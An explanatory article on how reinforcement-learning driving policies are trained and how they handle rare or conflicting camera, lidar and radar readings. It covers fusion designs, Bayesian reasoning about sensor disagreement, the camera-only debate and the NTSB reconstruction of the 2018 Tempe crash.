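# Reinforcement-learning driving policies and rare, conflicting sensor inputs

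## How a driving policy is learned from reward

A driving policy is the function that maps a vehicle's observations to steering, braking and acceleration, or to a short planned path that a conventional controller then follows. Engineers can write this function by hand as a set of rules or train a neural network to perform it. Reinforcement learning is one way to train the network. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and at each step a program computes a number called the reward, which might increase with progress and decrease after a collision. The training procedure adjusts the network so that it collects more reward on later drives. The finished policy's behavior therefore depends on the situations that came up in training and on what the reward counted. When two sensors contradict each other on a real road, or one fails in a way that rarely occurred in training, the network still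 outputs a command, but its training does not guarantee that the command is sensible.

### One control step

The vehicle's computer reads the sensors and issues a new command several times a second. In a car running software from Wayve, a London company, seven or eight cameras plus radar and lidar supply tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

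A camera records the brightness and colour of light. It is the only one of these sensors that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one, but it does not measure distance, which the software has to infer. Low sun, darkness and dirt on the lens all spoil the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project, credits lidar with millimetre precision in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar works at night, but fog, spray and airborne dust scatter its light. Radar sends out radio waves and measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. According to Waymo, it also works through the heavy rain, fog or dust that obscure cameras. Radar's picture is coarse, however, and metal surfaces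 can produce false echoes.

Sensor degradation is a loss of quality in one sensor, whether or not another sensor disagrees. Sensor conflict occurs when two or more sources, taken at face value, imply incompatible states of the road. Most systems use sensor fusion, which combines the readings into one estimate or learned representation before the system chooses an action. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time, and another that uses the result to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the vehicle.

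### State, reward and return

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, set out the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning for the case of a car. The state is everything about the road and the vehicle that bears on what happens next, including the child behind the parked van. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. An action is the command or path that the policy puts out. The return is the sum of rewards over a drive, and training tries to raise its expected value:

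$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right)$$

Here π is the policy, s₀ is the state at the start, and r is the reward that follows the action at step t. E is the average over all the ways the drive could unfold. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. For a policy that acts ten times a second, ten steps take one second, and a collision five seconds ahead would count about half of one per cent as much as a collision now.

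The reward combines every aspect of driving that counts in training into one number per step. *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving* (Carton, Filliat and colleagues, 2021) used a weighted sum of three terms in a simulator: closeness to a target speed (normally 35 km/h), closeness to the centre of the road, and alignment with its direction. With those weights, a car doing 30 km/h, half a metre off centre and five degrees askew, scores 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 points. A car doing 35 km/h, a full metre off centre and equally askew, also scores 36 (35 + 0 + 1), so the two count as equally good driving in training.

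The return depends on the state, but the policy receives only observations, which do not fully determine the true state of the road. This is called partial observability, and it means the policy must act on an estimate. For example, a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving, and a pedestrian who was visible a second ago may now be behind a bus. Kendall and colleagues observed that in theory the policy's input should represent all previous observations, and that a recurrent network can approximate this by carrying a summary from one step to the next. For their own task, following an empty lane, one image with the car's speed and steering angle was good enough.

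In traffic, the current sensor readings do not contain all the information a driving policy needs, so the policy needs memory. Suppose the lidar detects a solid object for two seconds and then drops out. A policy with memory can keep the object in its estimate of the surroundings, whereas a policy without memory has only the present readings, in which the road may look clear. However, memory can also preserve a mistaken estimate after the readings have changed.

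### One round of training

Many of the methods in use are policy-gradient methods. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to several actions and draws one at random, so that training includes the alternatives and their results.

A policy might receive a dim shape in the camera image and assign a 70 per cent probability to holding its speed and 30 per cent to braking. In one drive it happens to brake. When the drive ends or the car hits something, the program adds up the discounted rewards from the moment of braking onwards. It then compares this total with the return expected from that situation, which is commonly estimated by a second network, the critic. If the drive went better than expected, the procedure shifts the policy's internal values slightly, so that braking might get 32 per cent the next time a similar input arrives. If the drive went worse, the probability of braking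 falls. The braking may have had nothing to do with the result, so only the average over a great many drives gives reliable information. Carton and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common variant that limits how far a single round can move the policy.

A newer variant, described by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, does without the critic. It samples several candidate plans for the same scene, scores each of them and compares each score with the rest of the group. Plans that beat the group become more likely. If all the candidates score about the same, the update teaches the policy almost nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that this is especially common in driving, because most scenes are routine and nearly every plan does well in them. *CRAFT* (2026), a training method for driving policies, is motivated by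 a similar problem, that informative events are sparse when a policy learns from the consequences of its own actions. A sensor fault that never occurs in the training drives produces no update, so the policy's response to it is a by-product of updates made for other inputs.

### From a private road to city traffic

*Learning to Drive in a Day* presents an early demonstration by Wayve as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. Wayve fitted a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, with a single forward-facing camera and ran it on 250 metres of private road with a safety driver on board. The network's weights started at random values. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the return was roughly the distance covered without intervention. The on-board computer updated the policy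 between episodes, while the driver put the car back in the lane.

The policy trained on raw camera images for 35 episodes, which took 37 minutes, and then needed one intervention in the test. When a second network compressed each image into a short code, the policy needed only 11 episodes, or 15 minutes, of training to drive the route without intervention. The task was easy but not trivial, since a car that drove straight at constant speed went about 23 metres between interventions.

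These figures come from the best run of each version, on one short stretch of road. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could exclude the episode from training. The experiment therefore showed that a car can learn a simple skill from a very sparse reward in minutes, but it showed little about traffic or poor sensor readings. Kendall and colleagues warned that the training signal would weaken as the policy improved, because interventions would become rarer. Every later system has the same problem, because fewer drives contain anything to learn from as the policy improves.

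According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve extended its approach to complex urban scenes a year after the first test by using conditional imitation learning. In this method, the network copies human driving and also receives a route instruction, such as to turn left.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy human drivers, without using a reward. Each training example pairs an observation with what the human driver did next, and training reduces the difference between the network's output and the human's. Recorded driving is plentiful, and a network trained this way behaves like a person in commonly recorded situations. But human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If the network drifts slightly, it receives an observation unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution input), and its next mistake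 is likely to be larger. The training measure also does not capture everything that makes driving good. Yang and colleagues note that two planned paths can be equally close to the human's path even though one involves needless hard braking.

More data alone does not fix this. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were still not enough for plain imitation to handle complex driving, even though a separate perception system had already processed the sensor data. They altered the recorded drives to create near-accidents, and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. These changes gave the training an explicit notion of a bad outcome, though the method was not yet reinforcement learning.

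### What reward adds to imitation

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and its partners trained a policy on both reward and imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). The training objective combined the expected return with a weighted term for how probable the policy makes the human driver's recorded actions. The reward covered only safety. It was zero while the car stayed more than a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, and it fell as the car came closer. The policy had to learn everything else, including traffic rules, from imitation. The data were over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and this ranking served as a stand-in for rarity.

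They compared the combined policy with two imitation methods and with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data, the setting they focused on. A failure is a segment in which the vehicle collides or leaves the road at least once.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all test scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
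|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation inside the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's best-known result is that the combined policy failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitation methods on the hardest scenarios. Over the full set of test scenarios, it had no advantage. Imitation inside the simulator failed slightly less often, though the difference was within the spread between training runs, and its car got further along the route. As Lu and colleagues had predicted, the reward helped where recorded driving was scarce, but the car also drove more hesitantly. A small additional reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerves and abrupt acceleration.

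Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about sensors. The policy received a list of vehicles, road points and traffic lights from Waymo's perception system rather than raw images or lidar scans, so that system had already settled any disagreement between sensors. The other traffic also replayed its recorded movements and could not react. In a small sample of failures, 15 of the combined policy's 40 occurred when a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for the imitation method. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions, but it is impossible to say how many.

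Developers today usually train a driving policy by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, a stage they call post-training. They use this order mainly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces, and a network with random values does almost nothing useful in city traffic. An imitation-trained network can already drive, so it produces useful behaviour to strengthen. The reward can also be simpler, because the network has already learned from recordings the habits that are hard to write down. Many methods add a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version, so that the policy does not lose those habits as it learns to increase its reward.

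Within that order the arrangements differ a good deal:

- At the delivery-robot and robotaxi developer Nuro, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, left the drawing of paths to imitation-trained models and used reinforcement learning only to select among them. They tested the system on public roads, and remarked that policies trained by reinforcement learning were not yet in wide use, because rewards are hard to design and the training infrastructure is hard to scale.
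- *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path from a pretrained model and trains a second policy by reward to add corrections to it.
- *OPTED* (2026) trains a teacher by reward inside the simulator, where the teacher has direct access to the map and to the position of every vehicle. A camera-based policy that has already learned by imitation then learns from the teacher. Simulated driving scores rose by factors of 1.6 and 9.5 for the two models tested, with roughly a thousandth of the simulator use that direct reinforcement learning required.

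*OPTED* uses reward to train a teacher that does not need camera images, and the camera policy then learns from that teacher rather than directly from the reward. The system can still fairly be described as using reinforcement learning, so that description alone is of little help in explaining how a particular car comes to brake or not.

### What companies disclose

Of the large operators, Waymo describes its use of reinforcement learning most explicitly. In its 2025 account, Waymo trains its driving system with reinforcement learning in an "inner learning loop". The system drives in a closed-loop simulation, where its actions change what happens next, and receives rewards or penalties, while a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Waymo also states that a separate onboard layer checks the paths that the learned model proposes, an example of a safety filter. In that account,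 Waymo does not list the terms of the reward or their weights, or say how much of the training is reinforcement learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company has moved over the years from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, and that Tesla, Wayve and others go further in that direction.

Tesla discloses less. It credits an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training" with improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's release notes from June, but the entry does not describe the reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall describes a single large network that runs from sensor input to motion, and recalls a reinforcement-learning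 experiment from 2018. The interview does not make clear what part reinforcement learning plays in Wayve's current product. NVIDIA publishes tools that let other developers train driving models by reinforcement learning in simulation, using their own reward functions.

An outsider can conclude from such statements that reinforcement learning contributes to at least some systems now on public roads, but not that it caused a particular manoeuvre or crash. Imitation, hand-written rules or a perception error could equally be the cause, and only the company's own records could distinguish between them.

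### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

The consequences of a bad command also depend on whether a person is supervising. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, provides the common vocabulary. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

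At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the human remains the driver. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must supervise the whole time and be ready to take control with or without warning. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system. If its cameras lose the lane in low sun, the design relies on the driver to notice.

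A Level 4 system performs the entire driving task and cannot rely on a person to take over. SAE's (2022) chart of the levels gives the example of a local driverless taxi, which may have no pedals or steering wheel. A Level 4 system only has to work within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Level 5 would have no such limits. When a Level 4 vehicle determines that it cannot continue, it has to carry out a fallback manoeuvre by itself, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over. It has to determine this using the same sensors that may be the source of the problem.

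The same company may supply both kinds of system. Wayve (2026) announced commercial robotaxi trials for 2026 and supervised software in consumer cars from 2027. SAE assigns the roles according to the system's design rather than the driver's conduct. Under its definitions, a driver who has stopped watching the road while an assistance feature is engaged is still the driver.

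## What counts as a conflict between sensors

Sets make the definition of sensor conflict exact. For a reading z₁ from one source, let R₁(z₁) be all the road states in which a healthy source of that kind would plausibly give that reading, and let R₂(z₂) be the same for a second source. The two conflict when the sets have no member in common:

$$R_1(z_1)\cap R_2(z_2)=\varnothing$$

Suppose a lidar puts the car ahead at 40 metres, give or take 0.2 metres, and a radar puts it at 40.5 metres, give or take one metre. Any distance from 39.8 to 40.2 metres fits both readings. The difference is random noise, and a weighted average deals with it. If the radar instead gives 60 metres, no distance fits both, and an average would put the car at a spot where neither sensor found anything.

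*Multi-Sensor Conflict Measurement and Information Fusion* (2018) treats conflict as a matter of degree. Conflict increases as the sensors' intervals overlap less, and a sensor in high conflict gets less weight in the combined estimate. The line between noise and conflict is a design choice, because an engineer who allows for rare large errors sets wider intervals and finds fewer conflicts.

The definition also covers sources other than sensors, such as a stored map or the system's own memory of the previous second, because these can contradict a camera. But two sources can conflict only about something they both observe. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, separates competitive sensors, which measure the same thing, from complementary ones, which do not. A camera and a lidar can conflict over whether an object is present, but not over the colour of a traffic light, which the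 lidar does not measure. For the same reason, a sensor's failure to report an object counts as a reading only where the sensor should have detected it. If a camera detects a lorry at 150 metres and a lidar with a range of 100 metres reports nothing, the two do not conflict.

### Faults and shared failures

A dead sensor produces no conflict because it supplies no reading, and the software can usually detect that the data have stopped. A frozen sensor is harder to detect because it keeps repeating a plausible reading that becomes false as the car moves.

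A degraded sensor does not always conflict with the others. A muddy camera and a clean lidar can both correctly show that a road is empty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by their origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Any of them can lead to a conflict. For example, if a knock turns a camera by two degrees, the camera and lidar positions for a pedestrian 50 metres away will differ sideways by about 1.7 metres, even though both sensors deliver a clear signal.

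In a shared failure, all the sensors agree and are wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar miss because their algorithms have difficulty separating it from the background. A check for disagreement between sensors cannot detect this kind of failure.

### Four cases

**Steam or smoke** can make lidar and radar readings conflict. A lidar can register a "ghost" object when its light reflects from particles in the air, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) notes. Radar passes through the same cloud and may register nothing, so the lidar reading implies a solid object while the radar reading implies an open lane. If the cloud is only steam, the radar reading is right. But if somebody is standing inside it, always trusting radar could be fatal, because a person reflects radar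 much more weakly than a car does. In a thick plume, the camera and the lidar may both register a wall, which is a shared failure. Smoke has already led to a recall at the robotaxi company Zoox.

*Interactive Learning of Sensor Policy Fusion* (Bootsma, Franzese and Kober, 2021, Delft University of Technology) describes a small robot following a white line with white obstacles on it. The camera-based policy could hardly tell obstacle from line and would have driven on, while the lidar-based policy would have steered away. Both sensors were working properly. The camera's pixels were consistent with either a line or an obstacle, and they contradicted the lidar only once the policy interpreted them as a clear line. Whether two sources conflict can therefore depend on the stage of processing at which the system compares them.

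When a bus carries a printed picture of a person, the camera's detector finds a person and the lidar finds a flat panel. The raw readings are compatible, since a printed picture explains both, but the label "person" conflicts with the flat shape. In a stronger version, a mirror's reflection looks like a real object in the camera image while the lidar registers empty space. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) uses the mirror as its example of sensor conflict.

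**A map that contradicts the cameras.** Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors, especially useful in poor visibility. If the map shows an open lane and the cameras detect a row of cones, they conflict under the definition, and the cameras are probably right because the map is older. But the map is right if it contains a stop sign that a branch hides from the cameras, so neither source should always take priority.

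An attacker can also cause a conflict or a false agreement by sending signals that imitate real objects or mask them from a sensor.

### What two contradictory readings imply

A system that finds a conflict still has to act, so it needs the probability that an obstacle is there. In an example with invented figures, an obstacle is present at one moment in a thousand. The lidar detects 98 per cent of obstacles and gives a false alarm at 0.5 per cent of clear moments. The camera detects 95 per cent, with 1 per cent false alarms. Now the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera does not.

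In a million moments there are 1,000 with an obstacle. In 49 of them the lidar detects it and the camera misses it (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05). In the 999,000 clear moments, the lidar gives a false alarm while the camera correctly reports nothing 4,945 times (999,000 × 0.005 × 0.99). An obstacle is therefore present in 49 of 4,994 such cases, or about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as odds:

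$$\frac{P(\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{clear})}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.98}{0.005}\times\frac{0.05}{0.99}\approx\frac{1}{101}$$

The lidar's report multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 196. The camera's failure to report one divides them by about 20.

Low sun changes the second factor. If glare makes the camera miss 90 per cent of obstacles, its failure to report one barely lowers the odds that one is there. The same two readings now occur with a real obstacle 882 times in a million moments, and the probability of an obstacle rises to about 15 per cent, close to the 16 per cent that the lidar alone would have given.

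| Readings | Probability of an obstacle, camera normal | Probability of an obstacle, camera in glare |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an obstacle | 95% | 66% |
| Lidar only | 1% | 15% |
| Camera only | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Neither | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

In each row, both columns have the same readings and differ only in what the system assumes about its camera, so the system has to detect the glare before it can interpret the disagreement correctly.

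### When to brake

Let p be the probability of an obstacle, C the cost of a collision and N the cost of a needless stop. Assume that braking prevents the collision and that a necessary stop costs nothing worth counting. Driving on then has an expected cost of pC, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)N. Braking is the better choice when

$$pC>(1-p)N,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{N}{C+N}$$

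If a collision is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, so the car should drive on at 1 per cent and brake at 15 per cent. Whenever a collision is between about 6 and 101 times as bad as a needless stop, the right action depends on whether the system has detected the glare.

A collision with a pedestrian is far more than 101 times as bad as a needless stop, which suggests braking in both cases. But at ten readings a second, the lidar in the example would then cause about three false stops a minute, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. One remedy is to wait for several readings before braking. If the errors at successive moments were independent, three consecutive pairs of "lidar yes, camera no" would raise the probability that a pedestrian is present from 1 to about 49 per cent. However, a cloud of steam can give the same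 false return every time, in which case waiting delays the decision without providing new information.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not calculate this threshold. The rewards for collisions and for lost progress take the place of C and N, and the network's estimate of p is implicit in its internal values.

### When errors come together

The calculation multiplied the lidar's error rate by the camera's, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Both then miss one obstacle in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05). If the camera also misses every obstacle that the lidar misses, both miss 20 in 1,000. Shared errors also make agreement on an obstacle less reliable. If the camera gives a false alarm whenever the lidar does, an obstacle that both report is real about 16 per cent of the time instead of 95.

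Papers disagree about how independent real sensors are. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* claims that some pairs have completely uncorrelated errors, because bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks on three-dimensional handwritten digits viewed from different directions. The results indicate that the networks cannot be assumed to be independent even when their data differ, though the paper acknowledges that this does not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

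In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real drives. Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, the camera alone 8.6 per cent, the lidar alone 22.4 per cent, and neither found 31.2 per cent. If their misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed only about 21 per cent.

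Distance explains some of the excess, because far-off objects are hard for both detectors. But even within 10 metres, the two missed the same 5.2 per cent of objects, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The figures exclude false alarms and come from research detectors, so the gap will not be the same size in a production vehicle. They are still good evidence against estimating a safety margin by multiplying two detectors' miss rates.

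Disagreement is routine in the same data. In 31 per cent of cases, one detector found an object that the other missed. The better sensor depended on the object. The camera alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks.

### Where a system combines its sensors

The point at which a system combines its sensors determines whether anyone can notice a disagreement.

**Early fusion** combines raw or lightly processed sensor readings before the network identifies any objects. Many current designs do this slightly later, using features that a separate network extracts from each sensor's data, which is often called mid-level fusion. Combining the data before objects are identified preserves weak evidence, so a faint shape in the image and a few lidar points may together be enough to identify a pedestrian. With suitable training data, the network can also learn to give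 little weight to a washed-out image.

The disadvantage is that the network resolves sensor disagreements in its learned weights, which Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query before deployment. Possenti and colleagues make the related point that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car then drives normally with less protection than it appears to have. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) doubts that a single channel designed around three sensors could still interpret the road with mud on the camera, and favours separate subsystems that can each support safe driving.

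Some designs compare the sensors explicitly. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* measures how similar the camera and lidar features are, and uses the result to suppress false objects where the two disagree. Suppression is the right response to a reflection in a mirror, but it would remove the one correct reading when only the lidar detects a white obstacle.

**Late fusion** runs a separate detector on each sensor, then merges their lists of objects. A conflict is easy to see because one list contains an object that the other lacks, and engineers can log it and write a rule for it. But each detector discards its doubtful cases before the merge. If both detectors assign a pedestrian a probability of 40 per cent and report only objects above 50 per cent, the merged list omits the pedestrian and no conflict appears.

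Even a visible conflict does not show which sensor is at fault. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests, as an optional addition, predicting the present scene from earlier moments and checking which sensor's readings differ from the prediction. This would help if a camera suddenly failed. But a working sensor's readings would also differ from the prediction when it detected a child running into the road, so the test alone cannot identify the faulty sensor.

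**Fusion of policies** combines the actions proposed separately for each sensor. The system detects a disagreement only if it changes what the vehicle would do, so it spends no effort on differences that do not matter. Averaging the actions can be dangerous. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the averaged action steers the vehicle straight into it.

In the Delft study, Bootsma and colleagues trained a third policy that used both sensors. When this policy was uncertain, it followed whichever single-sensor policy was clearly more confident. If both single-sensor policies were confident but disagreed, the robot slowed down and signalled for a person to take over, and the combined policy learned from the correction. In simulation, on a 120-metre line with 21 obstacles, the method stayed closer to the line and needed fewer human corrections than a version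 that always averaged. Its typical distance from the centre averaged 0.23 metres over five runs, compared with 0.28 metres for the averaging version. In the worst run, the distances were 0.28 and 0.43 metres.

The robot's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, so it had time to wait for help. A driverless taxi at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and may have nobody on board to ask. The policies also learned by imitation rather than from reward.

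Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-modal policy fusion for end-to-end autonomous driving*, used reinforcement learning to choose among decisions based on different sensors. Their system, PolicyFuser, keeps one decision per sensor, picks the one with the highest Q-value (an estimate of the return that will follow an action), and then adjusts it using the others. They report that PolicyFuser had the highest driving scores among the methods they compared in the CARLA driving simulator and handled sensor failures well.

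The choice depends on how accurate the estimates are. If a camera misses an obstacle, the road looks clear and driving on has a high estimated return. If each Q-value were based on a single sensor, the rule would therefore tend to favour the sensor that missed the danger. Basing each estimate on all the sensors could avoid this, but would first require resolving the disagreement between them.

### Cameras alone or several sensor types

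Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has cited sensor conflict as a reason to remove sensors. In August 2025 he wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek, which is openly hostile to Musk's position, reproduces the post in full in *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

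The case for cameras alone starts from the fact that people drive by eye on roads built for people. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts this. In a 2026 talk, summarised in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he called cameras a reasonable choice for an assistance product or for roughly human performance, but said Waymo aims to be much safer than a human driver. The premise also compares only eyes and cameras, though people use much more than their eyes to drive.

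If the camera misses a pedestrian, a car without lidar faces the same danger as a car whose lidar and camera disagree, but with no sign that anything is wrong. This counts against Musk's next premise, that a disagreement creates an ambiguity that a camera-only car does not have. In theory, if a system knows its sensors' true error rates, an extra reading that uses no additional resources never makes its decisions worse on average, because the system can ignore the reading.

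Real systems do not know those rates exactly, so Musk's objection has some merit. Suppose the system in the example fails to notice the glare and still assumes that its camera misses only 5 per cent of obstacles. It will calculate a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle when the correct figure is 15 per cent. With the lidar alone, it would have calculated 16 per cent. Using both sensors makes the estimate much worse, although the error here comes from the camera. Electrek also concedes that badly combined sensors add noise.

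Musk has also argued that the available radar did more harm than good. In a private message in 2021, he told Electrek's editor that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, but that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. He said no such radar existed, which the editor disputed. His objection was therefore to the quality of the available radar, and a better radar could overturn it. Musk also said that contention between sensors is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". According to Electrek, this was false, because Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways with employees for years.

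A car with only cameras can still have conflicts. Two cameras with overlapping views can disagree, as can a camera and a map, or one image and the next. Removing radar and lidar eliminates some conflicts but leaves the car more exposed to conditions that affect all its cameras at once, such as darkness or fog. US regulators have investigated how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility.

Waymo's argument for several sensor types starts from their different weaknesses. Dolgov said in the same talk that the sensors are "not backups to each other" and that together they give a far better view than any one of them. This is mostly right, but Cao and colleagues counted misses shared between sensors, and heavy fog impairs both cameras and lidar. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) proposes measuring a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers, which is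 better than counting the sensors.

Dolgov also claims that with weak sensing, the safety curve "flattens out way too early", meaning that further work on the software stops making the car much safer. This is the most important premise and the hardest for an outsider to check. Waymo cites its more than 200 million driverless miles, but its cars also rely on detailed maps and a separate layer that checks planned paths, so the mileage does not isolate the effect of the sensors. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune (2025) that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another, because comparable safety metrics do not exist. A fair test would be to retrain the same system with and without lidar and radar and compare the results on the same roads.

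Present evidence favors using several sensor types in driverless cars, provided that the system can detect when each sensor is unreliable. Musk's question does not show that fewer sensors are safer, but anyone designing a system with more than one source of information has to answer it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had a lidar, eight radars and cameras on all sides, and its system recorded no sensor failure on the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

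| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
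| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's path |

Only the first change in classification was between sensors, from a moving "vehicle" based on radar data to an unknown object based on lidar data. After that, the classifications based on lidar data contradicted one another. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software combined its three sensor types through a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods and more recent observations. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path.

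Those positions were the most useful information the system had, because a series of them would have shown something crossing the road, whatever its label. Without them, the software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

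The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after the first detection. It did not brake then because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, to let the software verify the hazard or the human operator take over. The company told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake at maximum force just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

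Software was only part of the cause. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked away for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

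The NTSB describes separate stages for detection, classification, path prediction and braking, governed by rules that engineers had set, so the failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Any system that must act on unstable or contradictory evidence can make the same mistakes, including a learned policy whose memory does not retain an object's earlier movement.

Uber later updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. The company replayed the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before that time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

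## Why a trained policy can fail in situations it rarely met

Investigators of the Tempe crash could identify the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions because engineers had written it. A neural network's behaviour results from a very large number of numerical weights rather than written rules, and developers find out what it does mainly by running it.

During training, the policy draws actions at random, but developers can set the finished network to output its most probable action, so that identical inputs always produce identical commands. Even then, the policy is unpredictable in the sense that nobody can infer its command for an unfamiliar input from its average score. Suppose a test has 10,000 scenes, each scored from 0 to 100, and one of them contains a lidar fault. A policy that crashes in that scene, scoring 0, and handles the rest perfectly would average 99.99, compared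 with 100 for a perfect policy. That difference would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs.

### Rare events barely affect the training signal

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, showed why a large penalty for accidents does not solve this problem. In their model, a drive has a return between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one. Accidents with probability p contribute −pr to the expected return. When p is tiny and r is moderate, this term is too small to influence what the policy learns.

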